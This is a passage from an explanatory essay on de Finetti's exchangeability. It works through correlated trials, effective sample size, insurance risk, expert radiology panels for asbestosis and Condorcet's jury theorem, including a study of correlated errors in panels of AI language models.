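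The assumption also depends on how a person describes the trials. Schwarz adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a raven "blight" if it is among the first 100 and black, or comes later and is white. The first 100 black ravens are then all blight. Someone who judges ravens exchangeable with respect to being blight, and is willing to learn, will expect the next one to be blight too, and therefore white. Schwarz reports Skyrms's reply that this person is also reasoning inductively, by projecting a past frequency into the future. The reply is correct, but then two people can both follow de Finetti's account, see the same ravens and make opposite predictions about the next one. Their long-run agreement depended on judging the trials exchangeable under the same description.

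In *Probabilism and Induction*, Jeffrey finds a shorter answer to Hume in an earlier chapter of *La prévision*. It doesn't require exchangeability, and the only principle it uses is that probabilities add. Suppose someone learns that 21 of the first 100 throws of a die were aces, but not which ones. The probabilities of an ace on those throws must now add up to 21. If the person still considers an ace equally probable on all 101 throws, its probability on each throw, including the next one, must be 0.21.

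However, after learning the count, the person has to consider the next throw as likely to be an ace as each earlier one, and exchangeability does not generally imply this. Under Johnson's rule with every α equal to 1, each of the first 100 throws has probability 0.21 of having been an ace, while the next has probability 22/106, or about 0.208. Jeffrey anticipates the objection that the argument begs the question by relying on the opinion the person is trying to form. He replies that what the objector calls "information" is itself only a new and confident part of the person's opinion. That may be so, but exchangeability still explains more, because the prediction then follows from prices the person named before learning the count.

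Schwarz accepts that exchangeability may explain why people expect the future to resemble the past, since a person with limited memory needs opinions that can be stored as a few numbers. But he asks why it would be irrational to look at all the evidence and conclude that the sun will explode before tomorrow. If the only answer is that most of us started with different opinions, he thinks we have given in to scepticism about induction.

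Huttegger contrasts de Finetti's answer with a stronger one from Carnap's early work. Carnap thought that rational people must judge trials exchangeable when they have no evidence about the order of the results. If he was right, it would be irrational as well as unusual to expect the 101st raven to be white after 100 black ones merely because it was the 101st. De Finetti could not accept this, because he denied that ignorance alone makes probabilities equal.

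## Averages and long-run frequencies without independence

The law of large numbers describes how observed frequencies settle down in a long series, and textbooks usually derive it from independence. Someone who judges trials exchangeable but not independent needs another version of the law and should be much less surprised by long runs and lopsided totals.

Two people can both give success on each trial a probability of 1/2 but disagree about the probability of ten successes in ten trials. One judges the trials independent and gives it a probability of 1/1,024. The other puts equal weight on every success rate from 0 to 1, and so considers every total from 0 to 10 equally probable and gives ten successes a probability of 1/11.

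Both people expect five successes in ten trials, because the expected number of successes is the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the trials are independent. Cifarelli and Regazzini describe this as the first step in de Finetti's account of frequencies, in which anyone who gives each of a set of future trials the same probability must expect the frequency of successes to equal that probability. But the two people disagree about how far the frequency is likely to fall from 1/2. For 100 trials, the first gives a probability of 0.96 to between 40 and 60 successes, while the second gives 21/101, or about 0.21.

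### The variance of an observed frequency

Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. A single trial has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The *covariance* of two trials is

c = P(both succeed) − p².

It is zero if the trials are independent, and under exchangeability it is the same for every pair.

The total number of successes differs from its expected value by the sum of the n separate deviations. Squaring this sum gives n squares, each with expected value σ², and n(n − 1) products of deviations from different trials, each with expected value c. The frequency is the total divided by n, so we divide by n² to get its variance:

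σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

The first term is the whole variance for independent trials, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second term approaches c.

With equal weight on every θ, the variance σ² of each trial is 1/4. Two trials both succeed with probability 1/3, so their covariance c is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. For 100 trials, the variance of the average is 0.0025 + 0.0825 = 0.085. The standard deviation is 0.29, and it is still 0.29 for 10,000 trials.

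| Number of trials | Independent, probability 1/2 | Urn with seven or three white balls in ten | Equal weight on every θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

*Standard deviation of the observed frequency, as judged before the first trial*

When the judgement is extendible, c is the variance of θ under the mixing distribution, so the standard deviation of the frequency approaches that of θ as the number of trials grows. A longer series averages out the chance variation in individual draws, but planning more draws does not reduce the uncertainty, before the first draw, about which urn they will come from.

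### Averages that approach one another

In *La prévision*, de Finetti compared two averages, whereas the textbook law of large numbers compares one average with a fixed number. His result covers successes and failures as well as any other exchangeable quantities, such as the sizes of insurance claims.

Take the average of h trials and the average of k trials, and suppose that r trials belong to both groups. Write μ₂ for the expected square of one quantity (it is a number, unrelated to the mixing distribution μ) and m₂ for the expected product of two different ones. The expected squared difference between the averages is

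(h + k − 2r)/(hk) × (μ₂ − m₂).

The formula follows from expanding the squared difference into the squares of the two averages minus twice their product. Squaring the first average gives h² products, of which h multiply a quantity by itself and the rest multiply two different quantities, so the expected value of the square is m₂ + (μ₂ − m₂)/h. The same holds for the second average, with k in place of h. When the two averages are multiplied together, only r of the hk products multiply a quantity by itself, so the expected value is m₂ + r(μ₂ − m₂)/(hk). Combining these expected values cancels the standalone m₂ terms and leaves the formula.

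When each trial is a success or a failure, μ₂ is the probability that a given trial succeeds, and m₂ is the probability that two given trials both succeed. With equal weight on every θ, μ₂ − m₂ is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The expected squared difference between the success frequencies in two separate groups of 100 trials is then 2/100 × 1/6, or about 0.0033, so the frequencies typically differ by about 0.058. For two groups of 10,000 trials, the typical difference is about 0.0058.

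The expected squared difference limits how probable a large difference can be. If the two frequencies differed by more than 0.05 with probability q, the expected squared difference would be at least 0.0025q. For the groups of 10,000 it is only 0.000033, so q is at most 0.013. For any margin, however small, the probability of a larger difference goes to zero as both groups grow. The proof of this law of large numbers uses neither independence nor full exchangeability. It requires only that μ₂ be the same for every trial and m₂ be the same for every pair.

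The person who judges the trials independent with probability 1/2 has μ₂ − m₂ equal to 1/4, and so expects a larger difference between the frequencies in two groups of 100, about 0.071. The other person thinks that θ may be near 0 or 1, where almost all the trials would turn out alike. That person is therefore more confident that the two frequencies will agree, but much less confident about what they will be.

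So the averages approach one another, but the person cannot name their limit beforehand. *Random matrices with exchangeable entries* (2018) proves a law of large numbers for exchangeable quantities that differs from the classic one only in that the limit may be uncertain. For the urn with two possible compositions, the limit is 0.7 or 0.3. Regazzini concludes in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012) that de Finetti was probably the first to study sequences with this kind of uncertain limit.

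*Convergence of the probability of large deviations* (2014) examines a physical model whose correlated trials are exchangeable. In that model, the probability of a frequency well away from 1/2 does not vanish as the series grows, and the paper concludes that the law of large numbers does not hold. That conclusion is correct if the law means that the frequency approaches the probability that each trial had at the start. De Finetti's law for pairs of averages still applies to the model.

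### Why de Finetti stopped at finite numbers of trials

The usual *strong law of large numbers* describes a whole infinite sequence. For iid trials with success rate θ, the frequency of successes converges to θ with probability 1. Bingham (2010), in *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity*, calls the law "a supremely important result".

Cifarelli and Regazzini state de Finetti's strong law for exchangeable events in terms of finite numbers of trials only. For example, after enough trials, the probability that the frequency will stay within 0.01 of its current value throughout the next k trials is more than 0.999. The number of trials needed is the same for every k, whether k is a thousand or a billion. The law also holds for any other small margin and any other probability close to 1, though the number of trials needed may differ.

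To get from "for every k" to "for ever", we need *countable additivity*, which extends the addition law from finite lists of mutually exclusive events to infinite ones. De Finetti accepted only *finite additivity*. He defined coherence for finite sets of bets, and Regazzini points out that someone who used infinitely many bets would need extra conditions even to define the total gain.

De Finetti also thought that countable additivity forbids some reasonable opinions, such as the opinion that a lottery picking one positive whole number favours none of them. Each number must have probability zero, because any larger probability, added up over enough numbers, would exceed 1. Under countable additivity, the probability that some number is picked would then be zero instead of 1, so nobody could coherently hold this opinion.

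In a 1930 paper that Regazzini describes, de Finetti used this kind of lottery to show how the strong law can fail. In a simplified version, someone judges a series of trials to be like tosses of a fair coin, except that the lottery has picked a number N and every trial after the Nth will fail. The probability that N is a million or less is zero, and the same holds for any other finite number. The person's prices for bets on any finite number of trials are therefore exactly those for a fair coin. Yet the person is certain that the frequency of successes will tend to zero.

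De Finetti's finite version of the law remains true in this example, since the frequency will very probably stay near 1/2 over any finite stretch of trials that the person names in advance. In other versions of the example, the frequency swings forever between values near 0 and 1, or converges to a limit that can have any distribution. So, without countable additivity, a person's opinions about finite numbers of trials do not determine whether the frequency has a limit, or what that limit is.

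With countable additivity, such examples are impossible. The limit exists with probability 1, and its distribution is the mixing distribution μ. Cifarelli and Regazzini warn that in de Finetti's framework, the representation theorem need not mean that the trials are iid given some quantity θ. The theorem still gives the correct price for every bet on a finite number of trials.

Finite additivity has a strongly paradoxical consequence, however, which Lester Dubins found and Howson (2024) discusses. In a standard example, somebody tosses a fair coin to decide how to pick a whole number. On heads, they use the infinite lottery, in which every number has probability zero. On tails, they pick 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, so every number has a positive probability. Whatever number comes up, a person who follows the multiplication law will therefore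 be certain that the coin landed tails.

Ms A can exploit this. She sells Mr B a ticket for 50 euros that pays 100 if the coin landed heads, waits for the number, and buys the ticket back for nothing. He loses 50 euros whichever number comes up. Mr B's prices are still coherent by de Finetti's definition, because her plan covers infinitely many possible numbers and so amounts to infinitely many conditional bets, but that seems to give Mr B no good reason to be satisfied with them.

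Howson argues that a rule much weaker than countable additivity blocks the paradox. The rule also forbids the infinite lottery, so de Finetti could not have accepted it. Howson leaves open whether we should adopt countable additivity. Bingham, who works with countable additivity, recommends choosing between countable and finite additivity according to the problem, and notes that mathematicians have also proved strong laws under finite additivity.

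De Castro and Al-Najjar (2009), in *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability*, derive limiting frequencies from a person's preferences among bets. If those preferences treat the trials as exchangeable, the event that the frequency has no limit must be negligible to that person. This holds even when the preferences are too incomplete to determine probabilities. But De Castro and Al-Najjar assume that preferences are continuous, and for someone who maximises expected utility, this is equivalent to countable additivity. A follower of de Finetti can therefore reject the conclusion.

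### Small correlations in large samples

Whichever side is right about infinite sequences, the variance formula holds, because it concerns a finite number of trials. Its practical lesson is that a correlation too small to notice between two trials can dominate the average of a thousand. If ρ is the correlation between two trials, so that c = ρσ², the variance of the average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

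With 1,000 trials and a correlation of 0.01, the factor in brackets is 10.99. The average varies as much as the average of 1,000/10.99, or about 91, independent trials. Statisticians call this number the *effective sample size*:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Number of trials | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 |

However many trials there are, the figure never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

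Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses and assigns a probability of 0.1 to a claim on each this year. With a correlation of 0.01 between claims on any two houses, a claim on one raises the probability of a claim on another only from 0.1 to 0.109. The insurer expects 100 claims with or without the correlation, but the correlation raises the standard deviation from 9.5 claims to 31.

If the insurer has enough money for 130 claims and judges the houses independent, the probability of running out is about 1 in 1,000. If instead its opinion about the claim rate is beta(9.9, 89.1), which has the same mean and gives a correlation of 0.01 between houses, that probability is about 1 in 6. Selling more policies would hardly help, because the standard deviation of the proportion of houses with a claim cannot fall below 0.03, however many houses it insures.

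The effective sample size of 91 tells the insurer how close the observed frequency is likely to be to 0.1, the probability it started with. A statistician who wants to know how close the frequency is to its long-run limit needs a different calculation. In de Finetti's formula for two averages, let the second group become very large. The expected squared difference then approaches (μ₂ − m₂)/h, which equals

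σ²(1 − ρ)/h.

For a first group of 1,000 houses, this is 99% of the figure for independent trials. Someone estimating the limiting frequency can therefore treat the sample as slightly better than 1,000 independent observations. Treating it as only 91 independent observations would make their margin of error more than three times as wide as it should be.

The choice between the two figures depends on whether the source of the correlation will last. A year of claims is good evidence about the following year if the houses are correlated because nobody knows how well builders in the region work. But if they are correlated because one wet winter affects them all, and the next may be dry, the year's frequency mostly reflects that winter's weather. The 1,000 houses then provide only about as much evidence about the average over many winters as 91 independent houses would. Claims from different years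 are also not exchangeable with claims from the same year in this case, because two houses that go through the same winter have more in common.

### What happens to the bell curve

For a long series of independent trials, the distribution of the frequency is approximately a bell curve centred on p with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), by the *central limit theorem*. For an extendible exchangeable series, Kirsch shows that the distribution approaches the mixing distribution μ, which can have any shape, including a flat one when every θ has equal weight.

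Making the bell curve wider to allow for the correlation does not always solve the problem. For 1,000 draws from the urn with seven or three white balls, the frequency of white has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.20. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation puts the probability of a frequency between 0.45 and 0.55 at about 0.20. Under the person's actual opinion, that probability is less than one in 10²⁰, because the person is almost certain that the frequency will be close to 0.3 or 0.7.

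Bell curves still describe how far the frequency is from θ. If the urn has seven white balls, the frequency after 1,000 draws follows a narrow bell curve around 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The person's overall opinion is an average of this curve and an equally narrow one around 0.3.

In 1958, Blum, Chernoff, Rosenblatt and Teicher published one of the central limit theorems for exchangeable quantities that Cifarelli and Regazzini list. They found when the usual single bell curve, narrowing in proportion to 1/√n, still approximates the distribution of the average in an infinite exchangeable series. The quantities must be uncorrelated, and so must their squared deviations from the mean. This amounts to being certain of the mean and variance of the underlying distribution. Someone who knows the average error of a measuring instrument and the variance of its errors, but not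 the shape of their distribution, can therefore use the bell curve without judging the errors independent. With successes and failures, the conditions do require independence, since anyone who is certain of the mean is certain of θ and judges the trials iid.

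## Panels of experts judging the same case

Experts who judge the same case can share a source of error, because a case hard enough to mislead one may well mislead the others. A panel is supposed to correct its members' mistakes, so its reliability depends on how often they make the same ones.

Capotorti and colleagues study this problem in the diagnosis of asbestosis, lung scarring (fibrosis) caused by breathing in asbestos. Only examining lung tissue can settle whether a patient has it, and doctors seldom take tissue from living patients because they can do little to treat the disease. They rely instead on chest X-rays, where the scarring may appear as a shadow. Under the standards of the International Labour Organization (ILO), three specially trained radiologists read the film without seeing one another's verdicts, and two positive verdicts make a positive diagnosis. A worker needs such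 a diagnosis to win damages from an employer in court.

Four probabilities describe how accurate a reader or a panel is:

- *sensitivity*, the probability of a positive verdict if the patient has the disease
- *specificity*, the probability of a negative verdict if the patient does not
- *positive predictive value*, the probability of disease after a positive verdict
- *negative predictive value*, the probability of no disease after a negative verdict.

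Tweedie and Mengersen (1999), whose analysis Capotorti and colleagues reassess, calculated these for the panel by assuming that the verdicts are independent given the patient's true state.

### What blind reading leaves open

As long as nobody knows whether the patient is ill, each radiologist's verdict is evidence of what the next will be, even under Tweedie and Mengersen's assumption and even though the radiologists cannot influence one another. With the figures Tweedie and Mengersen obtained for a sensitivity of 0.82, a first positive verdict raises the probability of a second from about 0.14 to 0.62, because it makes asbestosis much more probable.

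Tweedie and Mengersen's assumption implies that someone who already knows the patient has the disease would learn nothing more from the first verdict. But in the earlier example of a shadow that might be plain or faint, such a person did learn from the first verdict.

Capotorti and colleagues therefore replace independence with *conditional exchangeability*. Write F for fibrosis, and + and − for the verdicts of readers 1, 2 and 3 in order. For a patient with fibrosis, the judgement requires

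P(+−− | F) = P(−+− | F) = P(−−+ | F)

P(++− | F) = P(+−+ | F) = P(−++ | F).

The same equalities hold for a patient without fibrosis. They express the view that if one reader disagrees with the other two, the dissenter is equally likely to be any of the three. They can hold whether or not the verdicts are independent given the patient's state.

Breast screening allows a direct test of independence, because follow-up eventually reveals most of the cancers that radiologists missed. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues followed 106,093 screenings in the Netherlands (*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, 2009). A single radiologist detected 63.9% of the cancers. If the verdicts were independent given that a woman had cancer, two radiologists would together have detected 87%, counting a positive verdict from either. They detected 68.8%. By these figures, the second radiologist found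 only about one in seven of the cancers that the first had missed.

The second radiologists were not fully blind to the first verdict, which may explain part of the shortfall. Some of the missed cancers also grew after the screening, so no reader could have seen them. The review *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* includes a smaller Dutch study of lung cancer on chest films in which the two readers were blind to each other's verdicts. One reader found 33% of the cancers and two found 46%. If the verdicts were independent and either reader's positive verdict was enough, two readers would find 55%.

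Statisticians who estimate the accuracy of tests without a reliable reference face the same problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that independence given the true state often fails because every test detects severe disease more easily than mild disease. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but treating one imperfect test as infallible was much worse.

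Exchangeability can also fail if someone knows how the readers differ. Moyo, Chuturgoon and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis*, had three physicians read 576 chest films of Zimbabwean gold miners, each blind to the others' readings. They agreed least about films with slight changes, as one would expect if a film's difficulty affects all its readers. But the first and third readers disagreed about whether there were signs of disease on about 120 films, and on at least 113 of these the first reader saw signs and the third did not. Anyone who knows this should expect a lone positive verdict to come from the first reader. Someone who knows only that three qualified readers will look at the film can still treat their verdicts as exchangeable.

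### Finding the coherent range

Under independence, the prevalence of the disease and a single reader's sensitivity and specificity determine every probability in the problem. With only conditional exchangeability, these three numbers are not enough, so Capotorti and colleagues calculate a range for each probability instead of a single value.

They use a result that de Finetti sketched in his Paris lectures and later named the *fundamental theorem of probability*. If a person has given coherent probabilities for some events, the coherent probabilities for any further event form an interval whose ends can be calculated. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, regards this as de Finetti's main contribution to the logician George Boole's problem of inferring the probability of one event from those of others.

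Recall the person who gives one event a probability of 0.7 and another 0.2, and wants to price a ticket that pays if both occur or both fail. Let t be the probability that both occur. The given figures then fix the probabilities of the other three cases:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both occur | t |
| Only the first occurs | 0.7 − t |
| Only the second occurs | 0.2 − t |
| Neither occurs | 0.1 + t |

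No probability can be negative, so t must lie between 0 and 0.2. The ticket pays in the first and last cases, which together have probability 0.1 + 2t. Its price can therefore be anything from 0.10 to 0.50.

Capotorti and colleagues then change the example. The person still gives the first event a probability of 0.7 but now judges the two events exchangeable, so the second must also have probability 0.7. The probability that neither occurs is then t − 0.4, so t must lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the ticket price between 0.40 and 1. At the upper end, the person is certain that either both events will occur or neither will.

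With more cases, a computer has to do the search. In *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, Lad, Dickey and Rahman recast de Finetti's theorem as a linear programming problem: finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when other weighted sums are fixed. Their version also accepts vaguer opinions, such as a range for a probability or a ranking of several probabilities.

### Sixteen cases and eleven conditions

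In the asbestosis problem, the patient either has fibrosis or does not, and each of three readers gives a positive or negative verdict. That makes sixteen possible cases. Capotorti and colleagues place these conditions on their probabilities:

- All sixteen add up to 1.
- Conditional exchangeability supplies eight equalities, four for patients with fibrosis and four for those without.
- The eight cases with at least two positive verdicts add up to 0.12, because 12% of panels return a positive diagnosis.
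- The six cases with exactly two positive verdicts add up to 0.0504, because 42% of positive diagnoses come from a split panel.

Tweedie and Mengersen supplied the last two figures. They had no direct figure for a single reader's sensitivity, so they compared the results of assuming 0.82 and 0.90. Capotorti and colleagues add each value in turn as a twelfth condition.

They also add seventeen inequalities that they think anyone would accept for trained readers. For example, a positive verdict is at least as probable for a patient with fibrosis as for one without. If a patient has fibrosis, a positive verdict never lowers the probability that the next will be positive. And if a patient with fibrosis has received one positive and one negative verdict, the third is at least as likely to be positive as negative. Most of these inequalities compare conditional probabilities with different conditions,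 so clearing the fractions produces products of unknown probabilities. The search is then no longer linear, though a computer can still carry it out.

| Probability | Independence, 0.82 | Exchangeability, 0.82 | Independence, 0.90 | Exchangeability, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of one reader | 0.958 | 0.797–0.992 | 0.894 | 0.797–0.956 |
| Positive predictive value of one reader | 0.734 | 0–0.932 | 0.466 | 0–0.657 |
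| Sensitivity of the panel | 0.914 | 0.820–0.915 | 0.972 | 0.900–0.972 |
| Specificity of the panel | 0.995 | 0.880–0.995 | 0.968 | 0.880–0.969 |
| Positive predictive value of the panel | 0.961 | 0–0.961 | 0.761 | 0–0.762 |
| Negative predictive value of the panel | 0.987 | 0.979–1 | 0.997 | 0.990–1 |

*The number in each heading is the sensitivity of one reader. The exchangeability columns include the seventeen inequalities.*

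If a single reader has a sensitivity of 0.82, independence implies that the panel has a sensitivity of 0.914. Under exchangeability, the panel's sensitivity may be that high or no higher than a single reader's.

The lower limit comes directly from the inequality about a third verdict after a split. The panel differs from reader 1 only when the other two outvote that reader. For a patient with fibrosis, this corrects a mistake in the case −++ and introduces one in the case +−−. The panel's sensitivity therefore exceeds the reader's by

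P(−++ | F) − P(+−− | F).

Assuming that the third verdict is at least as likely to be positive as negative after the first two split is the same as assuming that a panel is at least as sensitive as one reader. This is a reasonable opinion about experts, but it may fail when some patients are very hard to diagnose. In the example of the plain or faint shadow, each reader has a sensitivity of 0.6 and the panel only 0.594, because on a faint film two readers who miss the disease often outvote one who sees it.

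The source of the figure 0.82 suggests that the lower end of the range is plausible. The figure comes from a 1987 study by Kipen and colleagues of insulation workers with lung cancer. *Antemortem diagnosis of asbestosis by screening chest radiograph* (Mizell, Morris and Carter, 2009) reports that all of those workers had fibrosis in their lung tissue, but 18% showed none on the X-ray. If those films contained no trace of the disease, two more readers would have missed it as well, and the panel's sensitivity would also have been 0.82.

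### What a positive panel is worth

The panel's positive predictive value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.961. The 12% and the 42% come from X-ray readings alone, and they would fit a population in which nobody has asbestosis and every positive verdict is a mistake. With independence, the same two frequencies and the assumed sensitivity give a value of exactly 0.961, so much of what looks like information about the patients comes from assuming independence.

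To narrow the range, Capotorti and colleagues no longer fix the sensitivity. They require only that a single reader's sensitivity and specificity both lie between 0.82 and 0.90, and that a single positive verdict be right at least half the time. An experienced oncologist told them that the last condition was the least one should expect.

| Probability | Range under the final conditions |
|---|---|
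| Sensitivity of one reader | 0.82–0.846 |
| Specificity of one reader | 0.898–0.90 |
| Positive predictive value of one reader | 0.50–0.506 |
| Sensitivity of the panel | 0.852–0.898 |
| Specificity of the panel | 0.969–0.972 |
| Positive predictive value of the panel | 0.772–0.793 |
| Negative predictive value of the panel | 0.981–0.988 |

They conclude that a sensitivity near 0.82 is more credible than 0.90. Tweedie and Mengersen had leaned towards 0.90 because, under independence, a sensitivity of 0.82 would require a specificity of 0.958, which they thought too high. Exchangeability removes that objection, since it also allows much lower specificities.

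The narrow ranges are less impressive than they look, because the assumptions behind them are barely compatible. Capotorti and colleagues required a single positive verdict to have at least a 0.5 probability of being right, but their other conditions already limited that probability to 0.506. Much of the narrowness comes from the upper limit of 0.90 on specificity, which rests on a suggestion by Tweedie and Mengersen that sensitivity and specificity might be about equal. Allowing a specificity of 0.95 would widen the ranges.

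The oncologist's minimum may also be too high for some groups of patients. Mizell and colleagues examined autopsies of 242 people who had been diagnosed with asbestosis from X-rays, and the lung tissue confirmed the diagnosis in 89 of them, or 36.8%. Their definition required both scarring and asbestos bodies (coated fibres) in the tissue, and 64.8% had scarring of some kind. Most of these people came through a law firm suing local companies, so the figure may not apply to other patients. Still, a law firm's clients are the people whose claims the panel's verdict decides. Moyo and colleagues point out that the ILO did not design its classification for compensation, although several countries use it that way.

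### Is independence the best case?

In the table of results, the panel's sensitivity under independence is always at the top of the range possible under exchangeability. Capotorti and colleagues explain that independence maximizes the information gained from another radiologist. This is true of their problem, given their inequalities, but not of panels in general.

Suppose a person is certain that exactly one of three readers will be wrong, and considers each equally likely to be that one. Each reader is then right with probability 2/3, and the majority is always right. If the readers were independent with the same accuracy, the majority would be right with probability

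3 × (2/3)² − 2 × (2/3)³ = 20/27,

or about 0.74. The person's opinion is exchangeable, but the verdicts count against each other: after learning that one reader is right, the person lowers the probability that a second is right from 2/3 to 1/2. Capotorti and colleagues' inequalities exclude this, and so would the requirement that the judgement be extendible.

A hospital might seek negative dependence by choosing readers with different training, so that they tend to miss different things. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews Krishna Ladha's 1992 result that negative dependence between groups of voters can make a majority more accurate, even when some of the voters know little.

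Even if one rules out negative dependence, independence need not make the majority most accurate. Suppose that all three readers fail on the same ninth of the cases, and that on the rest they are independent and each is right with probability 3/4. A single reader is again right 2/3 of the time overall. The majority is right with probability 8/9 × 27/32 = 0.75, slightly more than the 0.74 under independence. When all three readers fail on the same case, no correct verdict is outvoted. For the same overall accuracy, each reader is then right more often on the other cases, where two correct readers can outvote a mistaken one.

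This depends on the shape of the curve 3θ² − 2θ³, which gives the majority's accuracy when three independent readers are each right with probability θ. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, point out that such curves bend upwards below 1/2 and downwards above it. Averaging over different values of θ can therefore raise or lower the majority's accuracy. For three readers with average accuracy p, the tangent at p lies on or above the curve exactly when p is at least 3/4. No mixture can then do better than independence, so none can at 0.82 or 0.90. Below 3/4, some mixture always does better.

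The correlation between pairs of readers also doesn't determine how accurate the majority is, an observation Braha and de Aguiar credit to Kaniovski (2010). Suppose three exchangeable readers each have a sensitivity of 0.82 and every pair is uncorrelated. The majority's sensitivity can still be anything from 0.903 to 0.968, depending on how often all three are right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

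In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet applied similar calculations to juries and assemblies. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the voters are independent and each is right with the same probability p above 1/2, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.51 and 100,000 voters, the majority is wrong about one time in eight billion.

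In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) blame the independence assumption for this implausible result. They imagine a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from talking to one another. The economists still read the same figures and rely on the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong, however many the government asks.

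In 1993 Ladha replaced independence with exchangeability. If the voters' successes are exchangeable and the group could grow without limit, de Finetti's representation theorem applies. Someone can then treat the votes as independent given a competence θ, which varies from question to question. In a very large group, the majority is almost certainly right if θ is above 1/2 and almost certainly wrong if it is below. Its accuracy therefore approaches

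P(θ > 1/2) + ½ P(θ = 1/2).

Suppose θ is spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9. A single voter is right with probability 0.65, the average of θ. Four fifths of the range lies above 1/2, so the majority's accuracy approaches 0.8 as the panel grows.

| Number of voters | Independent, each right with probability 0.65 | Exchangeable, θ spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
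| 11 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 101 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.80 |

With three voters, the two opinions hardly differ. With 101, the probability of a wrong majority is less than one in a thousand under the first opinion and about one in five under the second. Adding more voters is almost useless under the second, because the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right on a fifth of questions.

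Ladha proved that a majority does at least as well as a single voter under certain conditions on the distribution of θ, for example if all its weight lies above 1/2 or if it is a beta distribution with a mean above 1/2. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume a weaker condition: for every x > 0, competence 1/2 + x must be at least as probable as 1/2 − x. A larger group then never does worse than a smaller one, though its accuracy may stay below 1.

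Without some such condition, larger groups can do worse than smaller ones. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, half the questions are easy, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.99. The other half are slightly misleading, and the probability is 0.49. A single voter is therefore right 74% of the time. A majority of 10,001 voters is right on practically every easy question but on only about 2% of the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is about 51%. If the votes were independent, an average competence of 74% would make a majority of this many voters almost certain to be right.

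One might object that this still assumes the voters are independent, only now given the question. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept this and argue that independence is defensible only once all the shared causes are held fixed. But a government asking for a forecast does not know whether the question is misleading, so it has to average over the possibilities, like someone who does not know what an urn contains.

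### Voters who copy one another

Experts' votes can be exchangeable even if the experts influence one another. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, analyse voters who repeatedly copy a randomly chosen member of the population. A few people never change their minds, of whom α support the correct answer and β the wrong one. If everyone can copy everyone else, the votes are eventually exchangeable, and the number of correct votes has the same distribution as the number of white balls drawn from a Pólya urn that starts with α white and β black balls.

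As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy then approaches the probability that θ exceeds 1/2 under beta(α, β). With two committed supporters of the correct answer and one committed opponent, each voter is right with probability 2/3, and the majority in a very large group is right with probability 3/4. With twenty supporters and ten opponents, each voter is still right with probability 2/3, but the majority's accuracy rises to 0.97 because voters copy committed people more often and one another less, which makes their votes less dependent.

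In their 2026 paper, Braha and de Aguiar restrict whom each voter can copy. In simulations, networks with a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which voters copied only their neighbours. Braha and de Aguiar also describe a theorem by Pivato (2017) that large groups can still become reliable if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This can happen when people influence only those near them, but not in an infinite exchangeable group whose members are uncertain of θ, because every pair then has the same positive covariance, however large the group.

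Li and Hai measured such dependence in panels of AI language models, using 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject claims, solutions and computer programs with known correct answers. Asking the same model several times barely helped, because it usually repeated its mistakes. Models from different families also tended to err together, with an average correlation of about 0.6 between the underlying scores that Li and Hai's statistical model assigns to their judgements. If each member of a panel were right 80% of the time and every pair had that correlation, the majority would still be wrong in about 14% of cases even with an unlimited number of members, compared with 20% for a single member.

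They then estimated the models' accuracy and correlations on half of the items and predicted the panels' losses from mistakes on the other half. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.840 when the models were assumed to be independent and 0.906 when they were assumed to be exchangeable. Giving each model its own accuracy and each pair its own correlation raised the score to 0.967. However, dependence mattered less than the losses from the two kinds of mistake when choosing how many approvals to require. Taking those losses into account while assuming independence achieved about four fifths of the total improvement over simple majority voting.

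## Does exchangeability replace objective chance or presuppose it?

In the calculations about panels, θ stood for the voters' competence on a particular question. For a bent coin, θ looks like the coin's chance of landing heads, an unknown property that tosses help to reveal. De Finetti thought that exchangeability made such properties unnecessary. His critics reply that only someone who already believes in such properties would have a good reason to judge the tosses exchangeable.

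### Two readings of one formula

Suppose a person judges the tosses of a bent coin exchangeable, with half the weight of the mixing distribution μ on θ = 0.7 and half on θ = 0.3. Someone who believes in objective chance can interpret θ as the coin's chance of landing heads. On this interpretation, the chance is either 0.7 or 0.3, the tosses are independent with respect to that chance, and μ is the person's opinion about its value.

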